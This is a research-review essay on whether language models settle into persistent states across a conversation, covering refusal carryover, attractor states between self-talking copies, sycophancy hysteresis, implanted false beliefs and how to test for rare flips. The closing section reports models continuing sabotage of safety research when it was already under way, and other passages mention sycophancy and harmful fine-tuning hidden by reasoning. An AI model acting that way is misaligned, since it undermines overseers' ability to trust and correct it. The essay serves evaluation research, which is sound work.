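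On the first refusal dataset, SORRY-Bench, the average staying probabilities were 0.90 for refusing and 0.67 for complying. A model that is refusing has a 0.10 chance of stopping at each request, so a run of refusals lasts 1/0.10 = 10 requests on average. A run of compliance lasts about 3. The influence of the starting state fades much faster than these run lengths suggest, because the difference in refusal probability between a conversation that started with a refusal and one that started with compliance is multiplied by 0.90 + 0.67 − 1 = 0.57 with each request.

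| Requests later | Chance of refusal after a refusal | Chance of refusal after complying | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 33% | 57 points |
| 2 | 84% | 52% | 32 points |
| 5 | 78% | 72% | 6 points |
| 10 | 77% | 76% | under 1 point |

After five requests, an observer can infer almost nothing from how the conversation started about whether the model will refuse. The runs of refusal are long partly because refusing is common. A model that refused 77 per cent of the time regardless of its earlier replies would still average 4.3 refusals in a row, and carryover from those replies raises the average to 10.

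The starting state of a Markov chain of this kind always stops mattering eventually, unless the chain can't leave one of its states. The chain can still approximate a system with two stable states if it changes state very rarely. With staying probabilities of 0.99, for example, the gap would still be 82 points after ten requests, but the refusal figures are far from that.

The calculation assumes that only the latest reply matters. Simhi and colleagues found that replies two and three turns back also had some influence, though much less than the latest one, so the model's memory is somewhat longer than the table shows.

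### Carryover or similar questions

Placing similar questions together can produce a high trace even when a model's earlier replies have no effect. For example, a model with no memory might refuse every request about weapons and answer every request about medicines. If the list groups requests by subject, this model will refuse many times in a row and then comply many times in a row, so its trace will be close to 2.

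The paper includes two relevant controls. In one, the researchers shuffled the questions so that neighbouring questions were no longer alike. In the other, they shortened the list to 200 questions so that the same question came up in several of Llama's conversations. They then compared Llama's answers to the same question after replies that showed the behaviour and after replies that did not. The table gives the trace in each case.

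| Dataset | Similar neighbours | Shuffled | Same question, Llama only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (wrong answers) | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| TriviaQA (wrong answers) | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| SORRY-Bench (refusal) | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Do-Not-Answer (refusal) | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy, user right | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy, user wrong | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |

Shuffling removed most of the effect. Simhi and colleagues conclude that carryover needs a coherent conversation, and that a change of subject stops earlier replies from influencing later ones. But we would also expect this result if similar questions had caused most of the repetition.

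The comparison with the same question is more informative because it holds the question fixed and keeps the conversation coherent. Subtracting 1 from the trace gives the effect of the previous reply. Llama was 17 percentage points more likely to refuse a SORRY-Bench request if it had just refused another, and 5 points more likely on Do-Not-Answer. These effects are much smaller than the 57 and 59 points in the main experiment. The comparison isn't exact, since the main figures are averages over three models, but it suggests that similar questions account for a large part of the main effects. A 17-point gap after one request would shrink to about 3 points after two.

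Conversation history also made no difference to the response for most questions. Among requests that came up in several conversations, Llama refused in some and complied in others for only 10 per cent of those from SORRY-Bench and 16 per cent of those from Do-Not-Answer. Responses varied more often, for 33 per cent of questions, when a hesitant user proposed the right answer. History seems to matter mainly for requests near the model's threshold for refusing.

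Another limitation, more important for multistability, is that all the runs on the refusal datasets started with an example of refusal. Every conversation opened with a sample exchange, and in these datasets the sample reply was "I refuse to answer that question." Starting half of the runs with an example of compliance would have shown whether the opening example makes a lasting difference.

The paper's title refers to a "geometric trap" inside the models. For each dataset, the researchers averaged the activations at the start of replies that showed the behaviour, did the same for replies that didn't, and measured the angle between the two averages. The angles were 34 to 67 degrees for refusal and 6 to 14 degrees for wrong answers. Across the 18 combinations of model and dataset, larger angles tended to go with higher traces (rank correlation 0.78).

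This doesn't show that the angle keeps the model in one state, and the researchers say their work does not establish causation. When they shuffled the questions, the angles stayed about the same while the traces fell almost to 1, so a wide angle can exist without much persistence. Refusals also tend to begin with the same few words, which alone could widen the angle.

They also calculated traces for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on four of the datasets, leaving out refusal because the companies filter some requests before they reach the model. The traces ranged from 1.02 to 1.23 for GPT-5 and from 0.99 to 1.40 for Claude, broadly like those of the open models. These calculations used similar neighbouring questions, so the same doubt applies.

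### Output that undermines itself

Earlier replies don't always make similar replies more likely. The physicists Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo have proposed a theory in which a model's output can build up until the model switches to a different kind of content.

*Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations* (Johnson and Huo, 2025) starts with a simplified version of a single attention head, one unit of a model's attention mechanism. Each token is a vector, and the head averages the vectors of all tokens so far, giving more weight to those that resemble the latest token. The next token is the one whose vector overlaps most with this average. The overlap of two vectors, written A·B, is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers.

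In their example, A is a harmless prompt, B is good content and D is bad content. The head writes B three times and then switches permanently to D, because each B adds to the total in favour of D. The prompt overlaps more with B than with D, and after weighting, it contributes 0.196 in favour of B. But B overlaps slightly more with D (0.710) than with itself (0.672), because D is a longer vector that points in a similar direction. Each B therefore contributes 0.074 in favour of D. After two Bs, the total for D is 0.148, so the head writes B again. After three, it is 0.222, which exceeds the prompt's 0.196, and the next token is D.

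The number of Bs before the switch is

n* = (A·B − A·D) · exp(A·B) / [(B·D − B·B) · exp(B·B)]

rounded up to a whole number. Here it is 0.196/0.074 = 2.65, so the switch comes after three Bs. No randomness is involved, and the prompt and the vectors fix the tipping point before the head has written anything.

This is a sudden change after a slow build-up, but B was never a stable state, because every B pushed the head toward switching to D. D is stable because it overlaps with itself (1.00) more than with B (0.71), so each D pushes the head toward producing another D. Two stable states would require B·B and D·D each to be larger than B·D. The head would then continue with whichever kind of content it had started. The theory allows both possibilities, and which one applies to a real model depends on its overlaps, which have to be measured.

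In a later paper, *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, Johnson and Huo (2026) apply the idea to whole models. They average the activations of six good phrases, such as "The Earth is round", and of six bad ones, such as "The Earth is flat", and compare both averages with the average activations of the conversation so far. If the conversation overlaps more with the bad phrases, the theory predicts bad content immediately. If it overlaps more with the good ones, the theory predicts good content first, then a switch to bad content unless the good content makes more good content likely.

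They tested seven models of 124 million to 12 billion parameters on three prompts: whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous, and whether it is fun to hurt people. The formula correctly predicted whether the bad content would come immediately or after a delay in 19 of 21 cases. They compare this with the 50% expected from random guessing. But if most of the cases were of one type, always predicting that type would also do well, and the 21 cases aren't independent, because they come from seven related models answering the same three prompts. Huo and Johnson (2026) acknowledge both problems in a follow-up, *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*.

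The models, which include GPT-2, are also old, and none had the post-training used to make a modern assistant. In the follow-up, GPT-2 still started repeating itself after the researchers removed every component except attention, which supports their view that attention alone can cause tipping. But repeating a phrase is very different from changing a belief, and Huo and Johnson say their mechanism covers only one class of failures. None of these experiments tested whether the same model could keep producing either kind of content after the same prompt.

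Johnson and Huo analysed 207,443 chatbot replies in a Stanford collection of real chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm. The share of harmful content earlier in a conversation was the best predictor of harmful content in the next reply, with an odds ratio of 4.7, which would raise a probability of 10 per cent to about 34 per cent. A harmful message from the user just before the reply had an odds ratio of 2.7, and the length of the conversation made no clear difference.

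They argue that only their account predicts this order, because the first two odds ratios should be about equal if harmful replies simply came from conversations on harmful subjects. This doesn't follow, because a share calculated over many messages is a more reliable sign of a conversation's subject than any one message, so it would predict better even if the chatbot's earlier replies had no influence.

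The researchers partly avoided this problem by shuffling the order of replies within each conversation. Harmful replies followed one another more often in the original order than in the shuffled one. But users also stay on a subject for several messages at a time, so the clustering could come from their messages or from the model's earlier replies. The logs don't show which, because nobody held the users' messages fixed.

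### Models talking to copies of themselves

When two copies of a model talk to each other without a user, each responds to text that the same model wrote, so even a slight preference can grow over successive replies.

The best-known case is the "spiritual bliss" state described in Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4. Two copies of the model would discuss philosophy, thank each other, and finally exchange symbols or fall silent. Anthropic reported, as quoted by the online commenter nightpool, that 90 to 100 per cent of conversations quickly turned to consciousness and the models' own existence. Summaries often say that more than 90 per cent ended in symbols or silence, but the quoted figure covers only the early turn in topic.

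*The Claude Bliss Attractor*, a 2025 essay by Scott Alexander, explains the state as a slight bias that grows when a model repeatedly builds on its own output. For example, a bias of one percentage point toward spiritual subjects would be too small to notice in a single reply, but if it grew by a fifth with every reply, it would reach 38 points after 20 replies. If it instead shrank by a tenth each time, it would nearly vanish.

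This explanation needs amplified feedback, but it predicts a single end state because the bias always pushes conversations in the same direction. For there to be two stable states, a conversation that happened to lean the other way would have to drift further that way too.

Later experiments found that other models have their own end states. In early 2026, aryaj, Nanda and Rajamanoharan had two copies of the same model talk for 30 turns, starting from one of five open-ended prompts, such as "Feel free to pursue whatever you want" (*models have some pretty funny attractor states*). The most advanced models each had an end state that was roughly the same for all five prompts. GPT-5.2 designed frameworks and procedures, and Grok produced streams of invented jargon. Many conversations ended in loops where the copies repeated the same sentence or kept saying goodbye.

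Some of these tendencies were hard to suppress, and prompts changed the subject of a conversation more easily than its style. When the researchers told copies of GPT-5.2 not to design systems or frameworks, the conversation began normally, but by turn 22 the copies had produced a branching procedure for making decisions. When the researchers also asked them to talk about climbing, they stayed on the subject but discussed it in very technical detail.

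### One end state for each model

Ko and Geiping's *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* studied such end states more systematically. They had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one side supporting a proposal and the other opposing it. The two sides were sometimes copies of one model and sometimes different models. A separate program turned each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its content and style, and the researchers subtracted the average for each topic so they could compare where different debates ended.

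Debates between copies of the same model started close together, but over the turns each model's debates moved toward a different region. The same thing happened when the copies had neutral roles instead of opposing ones. When some debates were repeated with three different random seeds, each model's debates returned to a similar region.

One of their measures is weaker evidence of separate regions than it looks. They divide the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's own final replies, and take any value above 1 as a sign of separate regions. The average squared distance between two sets of points equals the spread of the first set, plus the spread of the second, plus the squared distance between their centres. The score therefore can't fall below 1, and two models with identical regions would score 2. The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron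 to 4.08 for Gemini Flash, and four of the eight were below 2. The divergence from a shared start and the repeated runs are better evidence.

When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 23.6 per cent closer together than the final replies from their debates with copies. The effect varied widely, from 68 per cent for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano to slightly below zero for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash. To see which model had moved, the researchers calculated

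α = (m − a)·(b − a) / |b − a|²

where a is the model's final reply when debating a copy, b is the partner's final reply when debating a copy, and m is the model's final reply in the mixed debate. A value of 0 means that the model did not move toward its partner, and 1 means that it moved the whole way. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average, 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano the highest, 0.67.

Chance differences between debates inflate these values, because the same reply a appears in both parts of the formula. If a happens to lie far from the model's usual endpoint, the next debate will probably end closer to it, which can look like movement toward the partner. For two models with the same centre and spread, α would be about 0.5 even without any influence. The replies themselves give clearer evidence of influence. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and other models did so more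 when paired with it than when debating copies of themselves.

These results show that each model's conversations tend to end in a characteristic region, but differences between models don't show that any one model has two such regions. If anything, the repeated runs suggest the opposite, since the same model kept returning to the same region.

The models' stated opinions come closer to testing this. Each model rated its own position from 1 to 5 after every turn, and the researchers assigned it opposing roles so that it started from both sides of the same topics. If both positions had been stable, each model should have stayed on whichever side it started. Instead, Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move toward the middle from either side, and some GPT models that started opposed became supportive. Grok stayed strongly supportive throughout. Each model also received arguments from the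 other side, so the movement may reflect ordinary persuasion, but it gives no sign that a model's own replies kept it in its starting position.

### Looking for several end states in one model

One study, a LessWrong post titled *Mapping LLM attractor states* (Bricknell, 2026), does report several states within a single model. Bricknell gave DeepSeek-V3 the 1,000 longest conversations from a public collection and then asked it which part of itself felt "most alive right now". Several statistical methods grouped the replies into five clusters.

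But the conversations were all different, and the clusters largely followed their content. For example, about a fifth of the conversations were close to pornographic, and these produced a cluster of sensual replies. A simple classifier given only the input conversation could predict the cluster with a kappa score of 0.505, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A system with only one stable state can also give different responses to different inputs.

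Another reader of the post objected that the unusual question may have created the clusters, and that a more neutral one might make them disappear. The conversations also came from a public collection, so the model had little opportunity to steer itself into a state through its own replies. Bricknell lists using conversations written by the tested model as a next step.

The OLMo models are a more promising case. In the experiment with paired copies, their conversations had no single typical ending. Some became calm, almost meditative exchanges, some repeated long farewells, and others were still making progress on a subject such as the Fermi paradox after 30 turns. The endings also changed with training. At one point during the first stage of post-training, every conversation locked into a word-for-word loop, while later stages produced more variety. But each version had only five conversations,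 each starting from a different prompt, so the prompts may explain the different endings.

Conversations between Claude models may also end in more than one way. *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation*, an informal account of a weekend's experiments, describes two common outcomes when a pair of Claudes talk: they argue about which of them is the real Claude, or they realise that they are in a test and greet the human running it. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarises a larger experiment from 2026, with 200 conversations of 30 turns each per model. Consciousness was the most common main topic for Claude Opus 4, but in only about 35 per cent of its conversations, compared with about 72 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Opus 4.6 most often discussed whether it was merely performing.

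Conversations between copies of one model can end differently. However, the 200 conversations used several versions of the opening instruction, which may account for some of the differences, and a main topic is not necessarily a state that the model would return to after a disturbance. Running a single version 200 times would rule out the instruction as the cause. If the conversations still ended in a few distinct ways, the researchers could go back to the turn at which two of them separated, swap one early reply between them, and let both continue. If the model's own replies decide its state, each conversation should then end the way the other originally did.

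## Whether a changed belief lasts

A model's own replies may help a new view persist, but the view lasts only if what the model reads next doesn't overturn it. Two models that give the same answer can react very differently to the next piece of evidence. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) therefore distinguishes the content of a belief, which is the model's current prediction, from its weight, which is the number of new observations that the prediction is worth.

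For example, someone who knows nothing about a coin and then sees k heads in n tosses should expect heads on the next toss with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). One head in two tosses gives 0.5, and so do 20 heads in 40. If the next toss comes up heads, the probability rises to 0.60 after two earlier tosses, but only to 0.51 after 40.

### How many observations a belief is worth

To measure weight, Li and colleagues gave a model some old evidence about a coin, added m new tosses, and asked for a prediction. They repeated this with different shares of heads and fitted the results with the formula

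prediction = c + a·π + S·κ

Here π is the share of heads in the old evidence, κ is the share in the new tosses, and c is a constant. The number a measures how much the old evidence still affects the prediction, and S measures how much the new tosses affect it. The weight is

w = m·a/S

Suppose there are 64 old tosses and 16 new ones. For an ideal observer, raising the share of heads in the old tosses from 25 to 75 per cent raises the final prediction by 0.39, so a is 0.39/0.5 = 0.78. The same change in the new tosses raises the prediction by about 0.098, so S is 0.195. The weight of the old tosses is therefore 16 × 0.78/0.195 = 64, which equals their actual number. If a model had an a of 0.4 and an S of 0.4, the weight of its 64 old tosses would be only 16.

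The researchers presented the old evidence either as a record of every toss or as a summary of the totals. They asked either how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses or how probable heads was on the next toss. Neither the format nor the question should affect the weight given to the old evidence, but across nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, 64 observations counted as 20 to 53 when presented as a record and as 9 to 151 when presented as a summary. The table shows the weights for five of the models.

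| Model | Record, next hundred | Summary, next hundred | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3 235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. Among the commercial models, GPT-6 Sol gave a summary 0.55 to 0.73 times as much weight as the record, while Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave the summary and the record each a weight near 64.

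Li and colleagues propose that a model estimates the answer afresh each time from the text in its context, rather than keeping a running count of its evidence. When three of the Qwen models reasoned before answering, they wrote out the old and new counts and added them. The same 64 observations then carried the weight of 58 to 67 observations in either form. The answer followed the written total even when the model had miscounted, which suggests that the weight of the evidence came from the text.

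Steering also supports this account. The researchers added a vector to the activations at the end of a record of 16 tosses, which changed the prediction about as much as a different record would have. After 16 new tosses, at most 12 per cent of this change remained in Llama 3.1 8B and at most 24 per cent in Qwen3 8B. When the difference came from real records, 42 and 43 per cent of it remained. The new evidence caused the loss, because the steered belief persisted when the model instead read an equally long passage about a library.

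Qwen3.8 27B, by contrast, kept 34 to 61 per cent of the steered change after 16 tosses, compared with 29 per cent for real records. This might be because three quarters of its layers pass a compressed state from token to token instead of attending to earlier positions, but one model isn't enough to tell. All these results apply to a vector added once. A vector that stays in place throughout acts as a constant in the threshold formula, and evidence doesn't remove it.

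A belief's weight measures how little each observation changes the prediction. It doesn't measure whether the prediction recovers afterwards, as it would from a small disturbance in a stable state. A heavy belief can still shift a little with each observation and keep each shift, like a crate pushed across a flat floor. The coin experiment also fits a straight line to the results, so the weight alone couldn't reveal a jump.

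### Persistence after injected text

A more direct approach is to disturb a model that has settled into a pattern and see where it ends up. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, did this mainly with GPT-4o-mini. The model repeatedly continued its own text for 30 steps. At one step, Kaplanski inserted a passage, varying in length between runs, that was written to fit the text but steer it elsewhere. A program then converted the last 4,000 characters of each run into numbers and grouped the runs by similarity.

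A passage of about 40 tokens, or two sentences, was enough for half of the runs to end in a different cluster from an undisturbed run of the same prompt. But two undisturbed runs also ended in different clusters about 35 per cent of the time, and any such experiment has to measure this chance divergence. With longer passages, the share of differing runs levelled off near 67 per cent, so the largest effect above chance was about 32 percentage points, at 400 tokens.

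Simple subtraction understates the effect, because some of the runs that the passage redirected would have differed from their partners anyway. Suppose that a redirected run always ends in a different cluster from its partner, and that the other runs differ at the usual rate of 35 per cent. If r is the share of redirected runs, the total share that differ is r + 0.35(1 − r). This total is 50 per cent when r is about 23 per cent, and 67 per cent when r is about 49 per cent. Under these assumptions, 40 tokens redirected roughly a quarter of the runs, and even the longest passage redirected only about half.

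Whether the change lasted depended on how much text the loop kept. In the main version, the model could see only the last 12,000 characters. Kaplanski counted a run as persistent if the passage moved it to a new cluster and it was still in that cluster at the end. Only about 16 per cent of runs met this standard, whatever the length of the passage. A looser measure required only that the run had moved and was outside its original cluster at the end. By that measure, the figure reached about 36 per cent for 400-token passages.

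This version comes close to the removal test, because the inserted passage left the model's context within 10 to 15 steps, and by then everything still in context had been added after it. If the model's own text were enough to keep it in the new state, most of the runs that moved should have stayed there. The low figure suggests that it usually wasn't enough, although the measure may be too strict. Just after the insertion, runs were assigned to clusters based on text that included much of the passage itself. A run could later leave its new cluster only because the passage was no longer in context, even if the passage still influenced what the model wrote. When Kaplanski classified only the final reply, persistence at 400 tokens rose to 27 per cent.

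When the model could see the full history, more of the changes lasted. The share of runs that left their original cluster and stayed out passed 50 per cent near 400 tokens and levelled off at 75 to 80 per cent by 1,500. The share that stayed in the same new cluster reached 51 per cent at 1,500 tokens, then fell to 32 per cent at 2,000 and 41 per cent at 3,000. After another 50 steps, these three figures were 53, 46 and 46 per cent, so the dip was mostly due to when the runs ended. With long passages, 74 to 79 per cent of runs left their original cluster for good when the text was varied, compared with 54 to 58 per cent when the same text was repeated.

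The full-history result is weak evidence of a second stable state because the passage was still in the context. In both versions, the clusters describe text, so a model can move between them by changing subject or style without changing a belief, or reverse a belief on the same subject and stay in the same cluster. The models are also old and closely related, and the only replication used GPT-4.1-nano.

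### Withdrawing the pressure

In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) tested seven open models from 2023 and 2024, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 500 questions from each of two multiple-choice tests. A user repeatedly argued for a fixed wrong answer, with growing insistence, and then asked the model to ignore those arguments and answer from factual knowledge. Shnaidman compared the probability of the wrong answer after this request with its probability in a clean conversation, and called the remaining gap sycophancy hysteresis.

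The extent of recovery varied widely. On the harder test, Qwen2.5 1.5B gave the wrong answer an average probability of 9 per cent in a clean conversation, 93 per cent under pressure and 73 per cent after being asked to ignore the pressure. On a test of common misconceptions, the corresponding figures for Qwen2.5 7B were 10, 93 and 11 per cent, an almost complete recovery.

Shnaidman then tried several ways to restore the original answers in the 14 combinations of model and test, and counted how many combinations returned close to the clean results on five measures.

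| Repair | Combinations restored |
|---|---|
| User asks the model to ignore the pressure | 2 of 14 |
| User retracts the claim | 2 of 14 |
| Model checks its own answer | 3 of 14 |
| Neutral summary replaces the conversation | 11 of 14 |
| Deletion of the whole conversation | 14 of 14 |

Adding trusted evidence while leaving the pressure in place also worked well. Accuracy rose from 37 to 93 per cent, and the models chose the user's wrong answer in 4 per cent of cases, down from 41. But Shnaidman built this evidence from the tests' answer keys, so it came close to giving the models the answers.

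Of these studies, Shnaidman's comes closest to testing for hysteresis, but its result has a simpler explanation. A model that just adds up what it reads would show the same gap if one retraction counted for less than several rounds of insistence. The gap also shrank as Shnaidman deleted more of the messages containing pressure, which fits this explanation. In the five combinations with large gaps, the average gap was 46 percentage points with the full conversation, 41 without the most insistent message and 28 without the two most insistent. It disappeared when all the messages containing pressure were deleted.

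Deleting the whole conversation would restore the old answers in any model with fixed weights, so the 14 out of 14 result isn't evidence about stability either way. Shnaidman also notes that the experiment can't separate the effect of the user's arguments from the effect of the model's replies, because the conversations contained both.

### Facts implanted by training and facts in the prompt

Deleting a conversation won't remove a false belief that comes from training. *Believe It or Not* tests how deeply models hold such beliefs. The researchers had a model write about 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, that treated a false claim as true. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They compared this method with direct edits to the weights and with the most convincing of 20 prompts that stated the claim.

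They first tested whether the model used the claim without being asked about it. A model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, for instance, might have to write software for an oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Both the trained and the prompted models generally applied their false facts in these tasks, while direct edits to the weights worked poorly.

The methods differed much more when the researchers challenged the beliefs. In one test, they told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to answer from first principles. In another, a second model pointed out contradictions for four turns. The prompted models often abandoned the false claim, but most beliefs from training survived. Some trained models tried to persuade the second model that the false claim was true. Letting Qwen3 32B reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made little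 difference.

Ordinary truth probes classified most false claims as true whether the claims came from a prompt or from training, so they did not predict that the prompted beliefs would be much easier to overturn. The researchers then trained stricter probes on Llama 3.1 8B to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. These probes detected most of the falsehoods but missed three of the five false versions of earlier events and every invented event dated after the model's original training data ended.

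Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge were the most likely to fail. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The same weights therefore produced different answers to different kinds of question.

Sutradhar and Roger tried to make false facts given in a prompt last as well as those taught by training. They fine-tuned a single model to accept any fact placed in a tag in the prompt. They counted a response as a success only if it acted on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source. On simple questions about facts it had not seen in training, Qwen3 8B's success rate rose from 9 per cent before training to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after 10,000.

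They borrowed most of their tests from the earlier work. If the tag placed New York in the Himalayas and made it the capital of Canada, they might ask for the altitude of Canada's capital. They tested resistance by having a user ask whether the model was sure and then say that authoritative references stated the opposite. A belief counted as surviving only if the model asserted it before the two objections and again after them. On questions about consequences and rough estimates, the method often did nearly as well as training a separate model on each fact. Under objections, it did worse than separate training but better than an ordinary prompt.

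Both studies found that facts contradicting basic knowledge are hard to implant. Their results differ for events after the model's training data ended, which were among the easiest facts to implant with documents but among the hardest to implant through the tag. Sutradhar and Roger suggest that the model attributes such events to the prompt because it has no other information about them. Their scoring counts any such attribution as a failure, although someone who says "according to this report" may well believe the report. Further training that penalised these attributions raised the success rate, but it may only have taught the model to leave them out.

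Neither study tests hysteresis, which would mean that the belief stays changed after the cause of the change is removed. Beliefs implanted in the weights, like the broad persona changes that follow narrow training, last because the changed weights are still there. A belief that survives four turns of argument after training on tens of thousands of documents could also just be strong. A better test would be to train the model on documents for the false claim, then on equally convincing documents for the true one, and compare it with a copy trained on neither.

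### Traces of an earlier history

Some other experiments compare different histories under similar current conditions. *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025) had models decide how much stock to order before they knew the demand, with high profit margins in one phase and low margins in the other. The starting margin still influenced orders after the margin changed. The effect weakened under some patterns of demand but did not disappear. This is a clear case of path dependence, but the earlier rounds could influence later orders without a second stable state, for example by serving as a reference point.

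*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) gave models equal amounts of evidence for and against their prior belief. The models kept that belief more often when the supporting evidence came first. Models that started with one document on each side also needed more evidence to change their view than models that started with one-sided evidence. The weight of the evidence could explain this second result, because balanced evidence can leave a prediction unchanged and still make it harder to change later.

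In a task with real feedback, however, *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains (2026)* found evidence against entrenchment. The study tracked models' beliefs about which experimental conditions would work best. An entrenched model's updates would tend to push it further in the direction it already favoured. The study ruled out this pattern, and its results suggest that the first round of data overwrote most of the prior belief.

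The experiment in which Igoe and colleagues paired supporting with opposing evidence has much of what a hysteresis test needs, including a baseline with no evidence. But they presented each pair in both orders and averaged the answers, which cancels the effect of order that a hysteresis test measures. They also used only one supporting and one opposing result in each pair, which may be too little evidence to push a model past a threshold.

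### The missing experiment

No study described so far gives a model enough evidence to change its view, then equally strong counter-evidence, and compares the result with a model that saw neither. Such an experiment would start with a claim that the model leans against. The experimenter would test each message in a fresh conversation to find supporting and opposing messages that change the log-odds by the same amount. A scripted user would then present these messages in different orders, and the model would reply after each one.

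The table shows how three simple systems would respond to five messages on each side, starting from a probability of 7 per cent. The first adds up log-odds. The second halves its current log-odds before adding each new message, which is worth 1 in either direction. The third is the group of beliefs with k = 1.5 from the equation m = tanh(k·m + h), where each message changes h by 0.05.

| System | No evidence | For, then against | Against, then for | Alternating, for first |
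|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up evidence | 7% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Favours recent evidence | 7% | 13% | 87% | 34% |
| Has two stable states | 7% | 93% | 7% | 7% |

The order of the messages affects the outcome in two of the systems. The system that favours recent evidence ends up near whichever side the latest messages support. The system with two stable states changes sides only if enough supporting messages arrive close together to push it past the threshold.

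A model that gives extra weight to early evidence could look similar, since its belief would also end up higher when the supporting messages came first. The experimenter could tell the difference by varying the number of messages. With an early-evidence bias, a single pair of messages should have some lasting effect, and the effect should grow gradually as more are added. In the system with two stable states, four messages for and four against have no lasting effect, while five of each leave the belief at 93 per cent.

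Making the two sides equal would be hard because the format of evidence can change its effect. In the coin experiments, the same 16 new tosses moved the estimates of two Qwen models about twice as far when stated as a count as when listed one by one. When Li and colleagues continued the old record on the same line instead of starting a new one, the new tosses had no effect on Llama 3.1 8B's prediction of the next toss. Supporting and opposing messages should therefore have the same format, and each should appear on both sides of the conversation in different runs. Matching the number of documents isn't enough either, because *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* found that paraphrases of one document can be almost as persuasive as independent documents.

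The control conversation should contain neutral messages of the same total length, so that length doesn't affect the comparison. The experimenter should measure the belief immediately after the last message and again after several neutral turns. The models' reactions to further evidence are not a good measure of persistence, because they also depend on how much evidence came before. Someone who has seen eight heads and then eight tails gives heads a probability of 0.5, as does someone who has seen no flips. After both see four heads, the first person's probability is 0.59 and the second's is 0.83.

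Experiments need repeated runs because runs can diverge by chance. If 35 per cent of undisturbed pairs differ, an experimenter needs about 170 pairs in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 50 per cent. Recording log-odds would usually require fewer runs and would show whether the final beliefs form two clusters.

A final version would replace the model's replies with neutral ones such as "I have read this" and leave the user's messages unchanged. If the cancelled-evidence runs differ from the control with the model's real replies but not with the neutral ones, the real replies are sustaining the new belief. If they still differ with the neutral replies, the cause is more likely to be the order or strength of the messages.

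## What flips mean for testing and monitoring models

Many tests of language models ask each question in an empty context, so they measure only the model's state at the start of a conversation. Adding more questions of this kind won't reveal a state that the model enters only after reading certain text.

The starting point of a test can clearly affect its result. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, no model sabotaged safety research without prompting. When sabotage was already under way in the context, however, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7 per cent of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 per cent, Claude Opus 4.6 in 3 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 in none.

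### How many contexts a test needs

Suppose that one context in 1,000 flips a model into harmful behaviour. If a tester draws n contexts independently, the chance that none of them flips the model is 0.999ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one flip, this has to be no more than 0.05, so the tester needs

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

Dividing three by the flip rate gives the approximate number of contexts a tester needs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a flip. For a rate of one in 1,000, that is 3,000 contexts. With 1,000 contexts, the chance is 63 per cent. If 3,000 contexts produce no flips, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about one in 1,000. At a rate just below that, a service with a million conversations a day would still have nearly 1,000 flips daily.

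To save effort, a tester might ask many questions in each context. Suppose that 1,000 answers come from 50 contexts, with 20 answers in each, and that answers from the same context have a correlation of 0.5. If each answer has a variance of σ², the sum of the 20 answers in one context has a variance of

20σ² + 20 × 19 × 0.5σ² = 210σ²

If the answers were independent, the variance would be 20σ². The actual variance is 10.5 times as large, so the 1,000 answers estimate the average about as precisely as 1,000/10.5 ≈ 95 independent answers would. For a rate near 50 per cent, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points instead of about 3.

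Even 95 is too high if the aim is to find a rare flip, because the test still contains only 50 contexts. If one context in 1,000 flips the model, the chance that at least one of the 50 does so is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5 per cent.

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) contains a real example of clustered answers. The researchers searched the reasoning of two models for mentions of a benchmark, test or experiment. They found none in 35,095 pieces of reasoning by DeepSeek V4 Pro and 37 in 44,240 by MiMo-V2.5. Those 37 mentions appeared in 8 runs, but would have appeared in about 35 if they had been scattered at random over 273 runs of similar length.

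Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, accounts for this clustering by asking each question in six wordings but counting it as one independent unit. Kaplan also compares two samples from the same unchanged model to see how much they differ by chance. When a test finds no change, Kaplan reports how large a change it could have missed.

The same study shows why tests should cover the settings in which people use a model. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5 9B on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three quarters of the advice was harmful. The change appeared only at 90 per cent. With reasoning off, the answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. An operator who turned reasoning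 off to save money could therefore expose a change that tests with reasoning on had missed.

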